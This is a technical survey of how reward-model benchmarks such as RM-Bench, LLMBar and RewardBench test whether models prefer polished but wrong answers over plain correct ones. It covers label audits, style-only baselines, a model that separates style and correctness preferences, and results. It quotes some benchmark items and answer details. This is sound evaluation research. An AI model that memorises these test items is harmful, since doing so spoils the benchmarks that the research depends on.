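| Domain | Prompts | Concise correct | Detailed correct | Formatted correct | Formatted wrong | Formatted wrong ÷ concise correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 | 489 | 12.2 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 | 438 | 17.5 |
| Maths | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 | 720 | 2.3 |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 | 658 | 1.3 |

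The difference in length between the two answers in a conflict pair varies widely by domain. In chat, a correct answer of 40 tokens may be paired with a wrong one of 489. In code, the wrong answer is only about 30% longer than the concise correct one, because a program can't be shortened much and still run. So a reward model that does equally well in both domains has done so in chat despite a much larger difference in length.

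Even the style-matched pairs are not perfectly matched in length. In chat, the wrong answer averages 16% more tokens than the correct one in both detailed styles, so a reward model that favours length would be slightly biased towards the wrong answer.

Removing the Markdown also seems to have removed content, because headings and asterisks can't account for the drop from 385 tokens to 172 in the correct safety answers. In the cat example, the formatted correct answer describes the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, but the plain-text version omits all three. Comparing the two styles therefore measures a preference for information as well as for formatting. Stripping the markup with a short program would isolate formatting better, because it would leave the wording unchanged.

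The three styles that Liu and colleagues use differ only in length and Markdown. They don't test whether adding an explanation to code affects the score, even though the team noticed that one reward model strongly preferred bare code. They also don't vary confidence, and Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone can hide errors from raters. Someone building test pairs could add an assertive and a cautious version of each answer, but each added style requires more checking, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of styles.

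### Checking that the correctness survived

The checks that Liu and colleagues describe apply to the original answers. Annotators confirmed that the correct chat answers were accurate and that the wrong ones contained the inserted error, and programs marked the maths and code. The answers were rewritten after these checks, and rewriting can invalidate a pair in several ways.

Summarizing a wrong answer may remove its error, so that both answers in a pair are correct and the reward model is scored on an arbitrary choice. In RM-Bench, if this happened only in the concise wrong answers, it would affect the style-matched pairs but not the conflict pairs, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. If a tenth of the concise wrong answers had lost their error, a reward model that judged only correctness would have to guess on those pairs and would average 95% on the concise comparisons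 instead of 100%. A builder would then underestimate how well reward models detect errors, and therefore how much of their failure on conflict pairs comes from style. The conflict pairs are also affected if a summary damages the correct answer, or if removing the Markdown from a wrong answer removes its error.

Rewriting a wrong answer in another style may also keep the error but make it harder to detect. In one RM-Bench prompt, the task is to write a Python function that rounds to the nearest whole number and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. Both detailed versions of this answer also state falsely that the built-in function rounds halves away from zero, while the concise version has the same faulty code without that claim. A reward model should score all three versions below the correct answer,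 but one that can't work out what the code does might still recognise the false statement, which appears only in the detailed versions.

For code and maths, the remedy is to rerun the unit tests and compare the final answers again for every version. For chat, the builder can record each inserted error and have someone confirm that it is still in every wrong version and in no correct one. That person should also check that the concise correct answer still answers the question and hasn't shrunk to something like the bare corrections in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

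Faulty labels can also be found after publication. Land and Bikel collected the verdicts of 114 models on seven public tests, four of them for reward models and AI judges. For most items, stronger models agree with the label more often, so a label is suspect when they agree with it less often. This method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items, and 81% of those were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In one RM-Bench chat item, the answer labelled correct was plainly wrong. In another test, a preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel attribute that label to an automatic judge's bias toward long answers, so the test's own labels reflected the kind of bias that a conflict pair should expose.

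However, if strong models share a preference for detail, they will disagree with correct labels on conflict pairs, and the method will flag those labels. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which flagged items were really faulty by weighing the judgments of several strong models, which might have the same preference. A person should check each flagged conflict pair before deleting it.

### Looking for leftover clues

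Even when every label is right, a reward model may be able to pick the correct answer without judging correctness. The usual test is to train a simple classifier on only the style of the answers. If it does better than chance on prompts outside its training data, style predicts some of the labels.

Using all nine comparisons removes the most obvious stylistic clues to which answer is correct. Each comparison between a concise correct answer and a formatted wrong one is matched by another in which the same two answers swap styles. A rule based only on which of the three styles each answer has will get one right and the other wrong, so its accuracy over all nine comparisons is 50%, counting ties as half. The conflict pairs should be interpreted together with the others because the rule "pick the plainer answer" is always right on the conflict pairs alone.

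Clues other than the three styles can still reveal which answer is correct. In the safety part of RM-Bench, the correct answer is a refusal for 284 prompts and the wrong answer is a refusal for 157. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would therefore score 64%, whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4o to begin its unnecessary refusals with a particular apology, and a fixed opening like this can show which answer is wrong.

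Matching the answers for length is not enough when they come from different sources. In *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which judges choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. They trained a logistic regression using only each description's length and the system that wrote it. It scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy. A judge model with seven billion parameters scored 66.5 after training on the descriptions, and another that also received video and audio scored 66.8. On pairs of similar length, the regression still scored 64.4, while the judges scored about 65.

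The judges did not receive the systems' names but could infer them from the wording. A classifier that counted words identified which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time, and people preferred some systems' descriptions far more often than others'. When people chose the description from the usually less popular system, the trained judges still chose the other description in 63–80% of the pairs. These labels record preferences rather than facts, but a judge could use the same clue in a test of correctness if one source supplied most of the correct answers.

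Having a single model write both answers avoids this problem. If a builder wants several sources, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the pairs so that any two sources beat each other equally often. They also recommend reporting results separately for pairs in which the source that usually loses wins. Selecting those pairs is an easy way to find something like conflict pairs in an existing test.

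#### Searching for clues nobody thought of

A classifier can use only the features its builder gives it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose the features. The model read examples without their labels and wrote short rules that a computer could run, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words. They then tested how strongly each rule predicted the label, corrected for testing many rules, and kept those that also predicted it on separate data.

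They applied this to RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that each prompt in the benchmark, outside one subset, has one chosen and three rejected answers. A randomly picked answer to one of these prompts is therefore a rejected one 75% of the time, and the figures below are hard to interpret without that baseline.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Surface feature | Label it predicts | How often the label is right | Baseline |
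|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 75% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 75% |
| Focus | The phrase "In summary," | Rejected | 92% | 75% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 47% | 25% |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 25% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 89% | 25% |

Length is a stronger clue in the Focus part than the 82% rejection rate for long answers suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 6.39, meaning that the odds of rejection are 6.39 times as high for answers over 300 words as for shorter ones. Together with the 82%, this implies that answers of 300 words or fewer were chosen about 58% of the time, more than twice the baseline. A reward model that simply favored shorter answers would have an advantage in this part of the test. In the Factuality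 part, favoring Markdown headers would help instead.

The Safety result is largely what one would expect from a valid test, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request and refusals often include an apology. The maths phrase is more worrying because it has no similar justification and may simply be wording that one of the models used often when writing the answers. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules predicted the label, though there could still be clues too complex for rules of this kind.

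Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these features, so they showed that the clues exist but not that reward models' scores depend on them. Their experiments on other tasks show that a clue can be present in training data without affecting a model trained on it. Nine surface clues affected one text classifier's verdicts, but three of those nine did not affect a second classifier trained on the same data.

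#### Reading a style-only baseline

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a more conventional check in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their 2,830 pairs test whether a reward model can tell which answer suits a particular user. They told one language model to write both answers, meeting the user's known criteria in one and avoiding them in the other. They then trained two logistic regressions on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no content. The other used token count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and sentence count.

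The two classifiers were right 61–65% of the time across the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers, but that seems too generous to the test, since chance is 50% and the best reward model they tested reached only 76%. Several of the others scored in the 60s, no better than a classifier that can't detect what the answers are about. A score of 65% on this test is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond style. This doesn't prove that the reward models used style, because the classifiers were trained on pairs from this test and the general-purpose reward models were not.

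In their second check, they had a language model paraphrase every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure, and scored the new versions with six reward models. Accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points, so the reward models were probably not relying on particular wording. The models may still have relied on length or layout, which a paraphrase can leave largely unchanged.

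A builder who uses a style-only classifier as a baseline should report its accuracy next to the reward models' scores, not just say that it is low. All versions of a prompt's answers need to be on the same side of the split between training and testing, or the classifier may recognise the prompt. Running the baseline separately for each domain also helps, because opposite style clues, like those in the Focus and Factuality parts of RewardBench 2, can cancel out in an average. If the classifier does well, the builder can rewrite the answers whose style reveals whether they are correct, or add the missing counterparts in which the correct and wrong answers swap styles.

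### Detail as part of quality

One objection is that these pairs penalise reward models for preferring features that make answers more useful. People often want detail, and headings make a long answer easier to use. Land and Bikel list some RM-Bench pairs as faulty for this reason. The correct answers in those pairs had been deliberately shortened, and Land and Bikel argue that their brevity could be a worse flaw than the error in the detailed answer.

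A reward model can favor polished answers and still pass a test of this kind, as long as style alone doesn't make a wrong answer win. In the toy model from the first section, this means the weight on correctness must be larger than the weight on style. With a weight of 2.0 on correctness and 0.5 on style, a polished correct answer scores 2.5, a plain correct one 2.0, a polished wrong one 0.5 and a plain wrong one 0. This reward model prefers the polished answer whenever two answers are equally correct, and it still ranks the correct answer first in every conflict pair.

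The objection is stronger when the longer answer contains more information. A student might learn more from a 489-token answer about Schrödinger's cat with one wrong term than from a 40-token answer with no mistakes. Extra information counts as content here, not style, because adding or removing it changes what the answer tells the reader. A reward model's preference for the longer answer may be defensible if several useful facts outweigh one error, so the pair is weak evidence of whether presentation affects the model's scores.

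This matters most in chat, where the concise answers are very short and some of the inserted errors are minor. A builder can put the errors in the main point of the answer, and can keep the facts the same across stylistic versions, changing only the wording and layout. The problem hardly applies to maths, where the concise answers still average 319 tokens, enough to include working, and a wrong final result defeats the purpose of the solution. Thoroughness doesn't make a harmful answer better either.

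Another check is to point out the error to human raters and then ask which answer they would rather have. If they still prefer the wrong one, the pair doesn't belong in the test. Raters should see the error first because those who miss it will also choose the polished wrong answer, and dropping those pairs would remove the cases that the test is for.

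## Telling a judgement of correctness from a reversed style preference

A reward model that always picks the plainer answer gets a perfect score on conflict pairs, because the correct answer in those pairs is the plainer one. To find out whether a model is judging correctness, a tester also needs its results on pairs where the two answers are equal in style or the correct one is more polished.

### The matrix of styles

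Liu and colleagues arrange the RM-Bench results in a matrix. Each row is a style of the correct answer, each column is a style of the wrong answer, and each cell holds the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the correct answer higher. Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
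| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that always preferred the plainer style would get 100% on Hard, 0% on Easy and about 50% on Normal.

Each average combines three cells that test different things. Comparing a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one tests the effect of length, while comparing a detailed correct answer with a formatted wrong one mostly tests the effect of Markdown. If a reward model rewards Markdown but penalises length, the two effects can cancel in the averages and be visible only in the nine separate cells.

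Papers also differ in how they combine the four domains. Liu and colleagues give chat, maths, code and safety equal weight, as do Wang and colleagues. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of editing a trained reward model to weaken its style preferences, and its overall figures match a weighting by number of prompts instead. That weighting makes safety a third of the total, and most reward models do well on safety. For a model called RM-Mistral-7B, the paper reports a Hard accuracy of 44.6%, but its domain figures average 37.8% with equal weights, so the averaging rule alone can move a model's Hard accuracy by about seven points.

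### High Hard accuracy without judging correctness

Among the 36 models in Liu and colleagues' results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the second-highest Hard accuracy, at 69.4%. Its accuracy was 67.6% on Normal and 57.5% on Easy, so it did worst when style favoured the correct answer. The other two models in the top three for Hard accuracy also did better on Hard than on Easy. A developer who chose a reward model by Hard accuracy alone would have picked one that prefers plain answers.

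SOLAR is a chat model, and its score for an answer comes from the probability it gives to the text. Normally the tester compares this with the probability under a reference model. Without a reference model, the score is just the log-probability, which falls with almost every extra token, so the scoring method itself can favour short answers.

SOLAR does detect some errors. Its Normal accuracy in chat was 82.7%, the highest of all 36 models. In maths, however, it barely beat chance on style-matched pairs, and its Hard accuracy came almost entirely from its preference for plainer answers. The table compares it with three other models on the same maths prompts, including a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on the Nectar preference dataset.

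| Model, maths only | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Nectar | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 44.5% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |

The InternLM and Tulu models have about the same Hard accuracy, but in style-matched pairs the InternLM model picked the correct solution 72% of the time and the Tulu model slightly less than half the time. The Skywork model has less than half the Tulu model's Hard accuracy, yet it is much better at picking the correct solution in style-matched pairs.

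Training can produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested whether weights based on length alone would work as well as patterning, a way of reweighting preference pairs that a later section explains. They gave a pair less weight the more the chosen answer exceeded the rejected one in words, and more weight when the rejected answer was longer. They left pairs with unusually large length differences at their normal weight. The formula gives a negative weight when the chosen answer was longer than average by more than about 0.4 standard deviations. The paper's convention is to swap the labels on pairs with negative weights, so the model learned to prefer the answer that had been rejected in those pairs.

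| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified training data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights improved Hard accuracy more than patterning did, by 30 points compared with 12. But Normal accuracy fell slightly, so the model had not become better at finding errors, and Easy accuracy fell by 41 points. The 9.4-point drop on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers come from other sources, suggests the damage extended beyond RM-Bench. These results come from a single training run, and Wang and colleagues matched the size of the weights to patterning's rather than looking for the best setting, so a gentler length correction might have worked better.

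Some recent work still relies on Hard accuracy. Liu, Miao and colleagues report that their method raises the average Hard accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, but their main results omit Easy and Normal accuracy. Their second test has a similar weakness because it uses only pairs of answers in which public voters preferred the shorter one, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. They limited each edit so that accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs stayed within a fixed margin, which makes a severe reversal less likely, but a mild reversal would still look like an improvement on both tests.

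### Estimating the two preferences separately

A simple statistical model can roughly separate a preference for correctness from a preference for style. It is an illustration, not part of RM-Bench. Suppose the gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong answer's score varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and measure everything in standard deviations of that curve. Let $d$ be the average advantage that a correct answer gets for being correct, and $b$ the advantage that an answer gets for having the more elaborate style. Then

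$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(d+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(d), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(d-b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. It is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The quantities $d$ and $b$ play the same parts as the weights on correctness and style in the toy model of the first section, but here prompts vary, so a model with $b$ larger than $d$ loses most conflict pairs rather than all of them.

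We can estimate $b$ and $d$ from the z-value of each accuracy, which is the number at which $\Phi$ equals that accuracy. Half the difference between the Easy and Hard z-values gives $b$, and half their sum gives $d$. The z-value of Normal accuracy is a second estimate of $d$, so we can check the model by comparing the two estimates of $d$.

Across all domains, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an Easy accuracy of 89.0% (z = 1.23) and a Hard accuracy of 46.6% (z = −0.09). These z-values give a $b$ of 0.66 and a $d$ of 0.57, while Normal accuracy gives a $d$ of 0.67. The table repeats the calculation for other models, including a successor whose accuracies come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

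| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $b$ | $d$ from Easy and Hard | $d$ from Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.39 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues, unmodified data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
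| Wang and colleagues, length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −0.34 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

In the older Skywork model, correctness and style have nearly equal effects, so they almost cancel on conflict pairs and accuracy is close to chance. The newer model has a weaker style preference ($b$) and a much stronger response to correctness ($d$). The change in $d$ matters more. Raising it alone to the newer model's level would have increased the older model's Hard accuracy from 47% to about 80%, while lowering $b$ alone would have increased it to about 57%.

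The length-only weights instead moved $b$ from 0.68 to −0.34 while $d$ fell, so the whole gain in Hard accuracy came from the change in style preference.

The model also helps in interpreting a fall in Easy accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that stronger correction for style lowered Easy accuracy compared with weaker correction, and describes this as a drawback. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because part of a biased reward model's Easy accuracy comes from its bias. Suppose a correction completely removes the style preference of a reward model with a $d$ of 0.6 and a $b$ of 0.66. Easy accuracy falls from 90% to 73%, Hard accuracy rises from 48% to 73%, and the average of Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy rises by only about three points. The correction has gone too far if Easy accuracy drops below Normal accuracy, or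 if Hard accuracy rises above it, by more than sampling error can explain.

### Where the estimates are unreliable

In every row of the table, Normal accuracy gives a higher $d$ than Easy and Hard accuracy do. Pooling probably explains much of this. The strength of the style preference differs between domains and between the cells of the matrix, which adds variation to the Easy and Hard comparisons and pulls their averages towards 50%. The styles match in the Normal comparisons, so this variation is mostly absent there.

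Within a single domain, the model can fit much better. For SOLAR, both estimates of $d$ are 0.06 in maths, and they are −0.02 and 0.00 in code. But the fit is poor on harmful requests, where the correct answer is a refusal and the two estimates are 0.82 and 1.19. SOLAR's style preference also changes direction between domains, with a $b$ of 0.17 in code, −0.20 in maths and −0.90 on harmful requests. The overall estimate of −0.16 does not show these differences.

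The direction of a length preference can also depend on what makes an answer longer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write correct solutions averaging 171 words and wrong ones averaging 184, then expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion. Several recent reward models preferred the correct solution less often after it was expanded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers who had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Some of the drop may instead come from mistakes that the Llama model introduced while expanding the solutions.

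One of the models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has a $b$ of +0.39 on RM-Bench. Both results can be right, because the longer RM-Bench answers often contain extra information, while padding a short maths solution adds little. An estimate pooled over all domains therefore can't reliably show whether a model penalises length in maths. Hard accuracy would not reveal such a penalty even within maths, because it leaves out every pair in which the correct answer is longer.

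When accuracy is near 100%, small changes in it produce large changes in the estimates. Going from 98% to 99% raises a z-value by 0.27, about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The z-values are also measured in units of the spread of the score gaps, so a model with less noisy scores will have a larger $d$ even if it gives correctness no more weight. The ratio of $b$ to $d$ is easier to compare between models than either number alone.

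### Sampling error

The three comparisons that each prompt contributes to Hard accuracy are not independent evidence. The concise correct answer appears in two of them, and the formatted wrong answer also appears in two. If a reward model fails to detect the error in one comparison, it will probably fail to detect it in the others.

Let $p$ be the accuracy, $n$ the number of prompts and $\rho$ the average correlation between the results of comparisons on the same prompt. The standard error is

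$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{3n}\,(1+2\rho)}$$

The 129 chat prompts give 387 comparisons, three per prompt. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is ±5.0 points if the comparisons are independent and ±8.6 points if the three for each prompt always agree. The correct margin lies between these unless results for the same prompt tend to disagree. Treating all the comparisons as independent could therefore make the interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

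The intervals for the other domains are again widest near 50%, at 6.5 points either way for code, 4.7 for safety and 4.3 for maths. The code interval may be too narrow, because HumanEvalPack contains the same 164 problems in six programming languages, so some of the 228 prompts must share a problem. Averaging the four domains equally reduces the widest interval to about 3 points either way.

The number of chat prompts also differs between papers. Liu and colleagues give two counts, 183 and 129, and their chat percentages fit 183. For example, they report a Hard accuracy of 33.88%, which is 186 out of 549 comparisons (three per prompt), and no whole number out of 387 gives that percentage. The chat figures of Liu, Miao and colleagues fit 129 prompts. The change in prompts could explain a difference of a few points between a chat score from 2024 and one from 2026.

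Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues trained their baseline with five random seeds, and its Hard accuracy in chat averaged 29.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That deviation reflects only differences between training runs, because all five models were tested on the same prompts. Different prompts could change the result by nearly 8 points either way.

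A tester can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. The tester draws prompts from the test at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, keeping each prompt's nine comparisons together, and then recalculates the accuracies. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two reward models, or one model before and after a remedy, the tester should calculate the difference between them in each sample. Some prompts are hard for both models, so the interval for the difference is often narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

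The same procedure can show whether a reversed preference is real. SOLAR's Hard accuracy exceeds its Easy accuracy by 7.5 points in chat and by 15.5 points in maths. The chat gap could be chance, since it comes from only 183 prompts. Chance could account for at most about 8.5 points across the 529 maths prompts, so the maths reversal is real.

### What to report

A report on a reward model should at least give Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy for each domain, with intervals that treat the prompt as the unit of sampling. If it also gives an overall figure, it should state how the domains are weighted and how many prompts each contains. A report on a remedy should give all of these figures from before and after the remedy was applied, on the same prompts. Publishing the nine cells as well takes little extra space and lets readers check whether a preference for formatting is hiding a dislike of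 length.

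## What reward models have scored when the wrong answer has the better style

In 2024, most reward models scored a polished wrong answer higher than a plain correct one more than half the time. By 2025, one eight-billion-parameter model scored the correct answer higher in 86.5% of such pairs. The results below are for models that output a score directly, with a few judge models for comparison.

### Worse than guessing on LLMBar

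In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the wrong output tends to look better but doesn't follow the instruction. Zeng and colleagues ran three trained models on it in 2023. Two were reward models from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for experiments with preference training, one trained on labels from language models and the other on human labels. The third, SteamSHP, compares two outputs at once. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judge models, which are language models trained to grade or compare answers. Each adversarial figure below is the unweighted mean of the results for LLMBar's four groups of adversarial pairs.

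| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, labels from language models | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| SteamSHP | 63.5% | 31.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% |

A model that couldn't tell the outputs apart would score about 50%, so something about the wrong outputs led these models to prefer them. The filtering against ChatGPT-based judges exaggerates the effect. Those judges also came from AlpacaFarm, and a reward model trained on labels from language models may make the same mistakes. In the largest group of pairs, the reward model trained on such labels was right only 17.9% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the one trained on human labels.

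Huang and colleagues suggest that language models favour fluent text because their original training taught them to produce it. As evidence, they cite a classifier built on DeBERTa, a smaller model that doesn't generate text. It averaged 39.9% on the adversarial pairs, which is better than the four judge models but worse than guessing.

Later reward models did much better on pairs like these. Lambert and colleagues put LLMBar into RewardBench, where it makes up most of the Chat-Hard section. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a Chat-Hard accuracy of 91.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a model from 2024. But most wrong outputs in LLMBar answer a different instruction, and a model can detect that without checking any facts. The revised version of the same model had a Hard accuracy of 42.1% on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are on topic but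 contain an error.

### RM-Bench in 2024

Of the 36 models that Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench, 26 were less than 50% accurate on Hard. Four of the other ten did better on Hard than on Easy, so at least part of their Hard accuracy came from a preference for plain answers. The remaining six scored between 50.2% and 56.1% on Hard.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average, 70.1%, and a Hard accuracy of 46.6%. The Hard figure combines very different results, which the table lists separately. The table also gives the previous section's estimates of the strength of the style preference, $b$, and the response to correctness, $d$, which is taken here from Normal accuracy.

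| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | $b$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 0.27 | 1.51 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 0.20 | 2.27 |

Excluding safety questions, the average Hard accuracy is 31%. On questions of fact, maths and programming, the leading reward model of the time therefore scored the more polished wrong answer higher about seven times in ten.

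The model's accuracy when the wrong answer has the better style is similar in chat and code, but for different reasons. In chat, it picked the correct answer 80% of the time when styles matched, so it could distinguish most correct answers from wrong ones but gave style more weight when the two conflicted. In code, it did only slightly better than guessing even when styles matched. Removing its style preference entirely would bring its accuracy on the conflicting pairs to about 80% in chat but only about 57% in code.

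### Why refusals are easy to judge and code is hard

A refusal usually opens with an apology or says that the model can't help, so a reward model can recognise it without checking any facts. The reward model still has to classify the request as harmful or harmless, but most of the harmful prompts are blatant, such as those asking how to make a bomb.

Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which rates correctness and verbosity separately. They plotted both ratings for concise and detailed answers. The correctness rating separated correct answers from wrong ones in safety, but in maths and code the two groups overlapped heavily, so the rating did not reliably distinguish them.

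A model can also detect a refusal and still have learned to score it low. On harmful requests, one 13-billion-parameter Tulu model in the test, trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, scored the refusal higher 45.5% of the time when styles matched and 8.3% of the time when the harmful answer was more elaborate. Another model trained on the same votes scored the helpful answer higher on 94.3% of harmless requests but the refusal higher on only 29.8% of harmful ones, again with matched styles. It seems to have learned to favour whichever answer helps. This looks like a problem with what the labels rewarded, since helping and refusing are easy to tell apart.

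Style can also affect whether a reward model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. One harmless prompt asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The short correct answer suggests air strikes and tanks, while the most elaborate wrong answer declines and offers formatted advice on teamwork and respecting other players. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the helpful answer in 79.6% of such pairs when the styles matched and in 49.0% when the refusal was more elaborate.

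In code, a correct and a wrong program may differ by one line, and both may look competent. A reward model that outputs a score directly has to assess what the program does without running it or generating any reasoning. On code pairs with matched styles, all 36 models scored between 48.1% and 60.5%, with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model scoring highest. With only 228 prompts, many of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. The prompts were also deliberately hard, chosen because GPT-4o was unreliable on them.

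Maths was somewhat easier, with a best result of 71.6% when styles matched, perhaps because a written solution sometimes contains a visible contradiction. In one RM-Bench prompt, the task is to find where $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. The tangent is undefined at $\pi/2$, so the solution must exclude $x=0$. The wrong solution correctly gives $\arccos(0)=\pi/2$ but excludes $x^2=1$ instead. A reader can catch this without solving the problem, but faulty programs seldom contain such a hint.

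### Implicit rewards from direct preference optimisation

Some of the models in RM-Bench were never trained to output a score. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses preference pairs to train a language model directly, without a separate reward model. The trained language model then implies a reward for any answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

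Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the trained model gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. The constant $\beta$ only changes the scale. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. An answer therefore scores high if preference training made it more likely.

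Liu and colleagues compared these implicit rewards with ordinary reward models, which they call classifiers. They used pairs of 13-billion-parameter Tulu models, with both models in a pair trained on the same preference dataset.

| Training data | Easy: classifier | Easy: implicit | Normal: classifier | Normal: implicit | Hard: classifier | Hard: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 53.6% | 61.4% | 63.0% | 49.7% | 69.6% |
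| StackExchange | 86.7% | 79.5% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 37.2% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 86.7% | 55.5% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 25.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0% | 82.8% | 54.2% | 60.2% | 15.5% | 29.5% |

The implicit reward had the higher overall average on every dataset, by 2 to 5 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models show promise as reward models. It also did better on every dataset when the answers had matching styles. But its effect on style preference was inconsistent, as it raised Hard accuracy on three datasets and lowered it by 20 points on Nectar. On HH-RLHF, Hard accuracy rose by 20 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 16 and Normal accuracy barely changed, so that model had mostly shifted its preference towards plainer answers.

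The advantage is also concentrated in chat, where the implicit rewards averaged 8 to 13 points higher. In code they were never more than about 3 points ahead, and in maths they were behind on two of the four datasets. So the comparison gives little reason to expect DPO to help with the errors that reward models most often miss.

The method also needs the reference model. When Liu and colleagues left it out, the implicit rewards did worse than the classifiers on all four datasets. They take this as evidence that the reference model explains the implicit rewards' advantage. The reference model may help partly by cancelling the bias of raw probabilities toward short answers. These results come from one family of models, with one training run per dataset and method, and classifiers have had the highest scores since then.

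### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its siblings

*Skywork-Reward-V2* introduced eight reward models in 2025, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their design and Bradley–Terry objective are standard, but their training data is new. It consists of about 26 million curated preference pairs, which a later section describes. The table compares these models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the best RM-Bench average among the earlier reward models in the paper.

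| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $b$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
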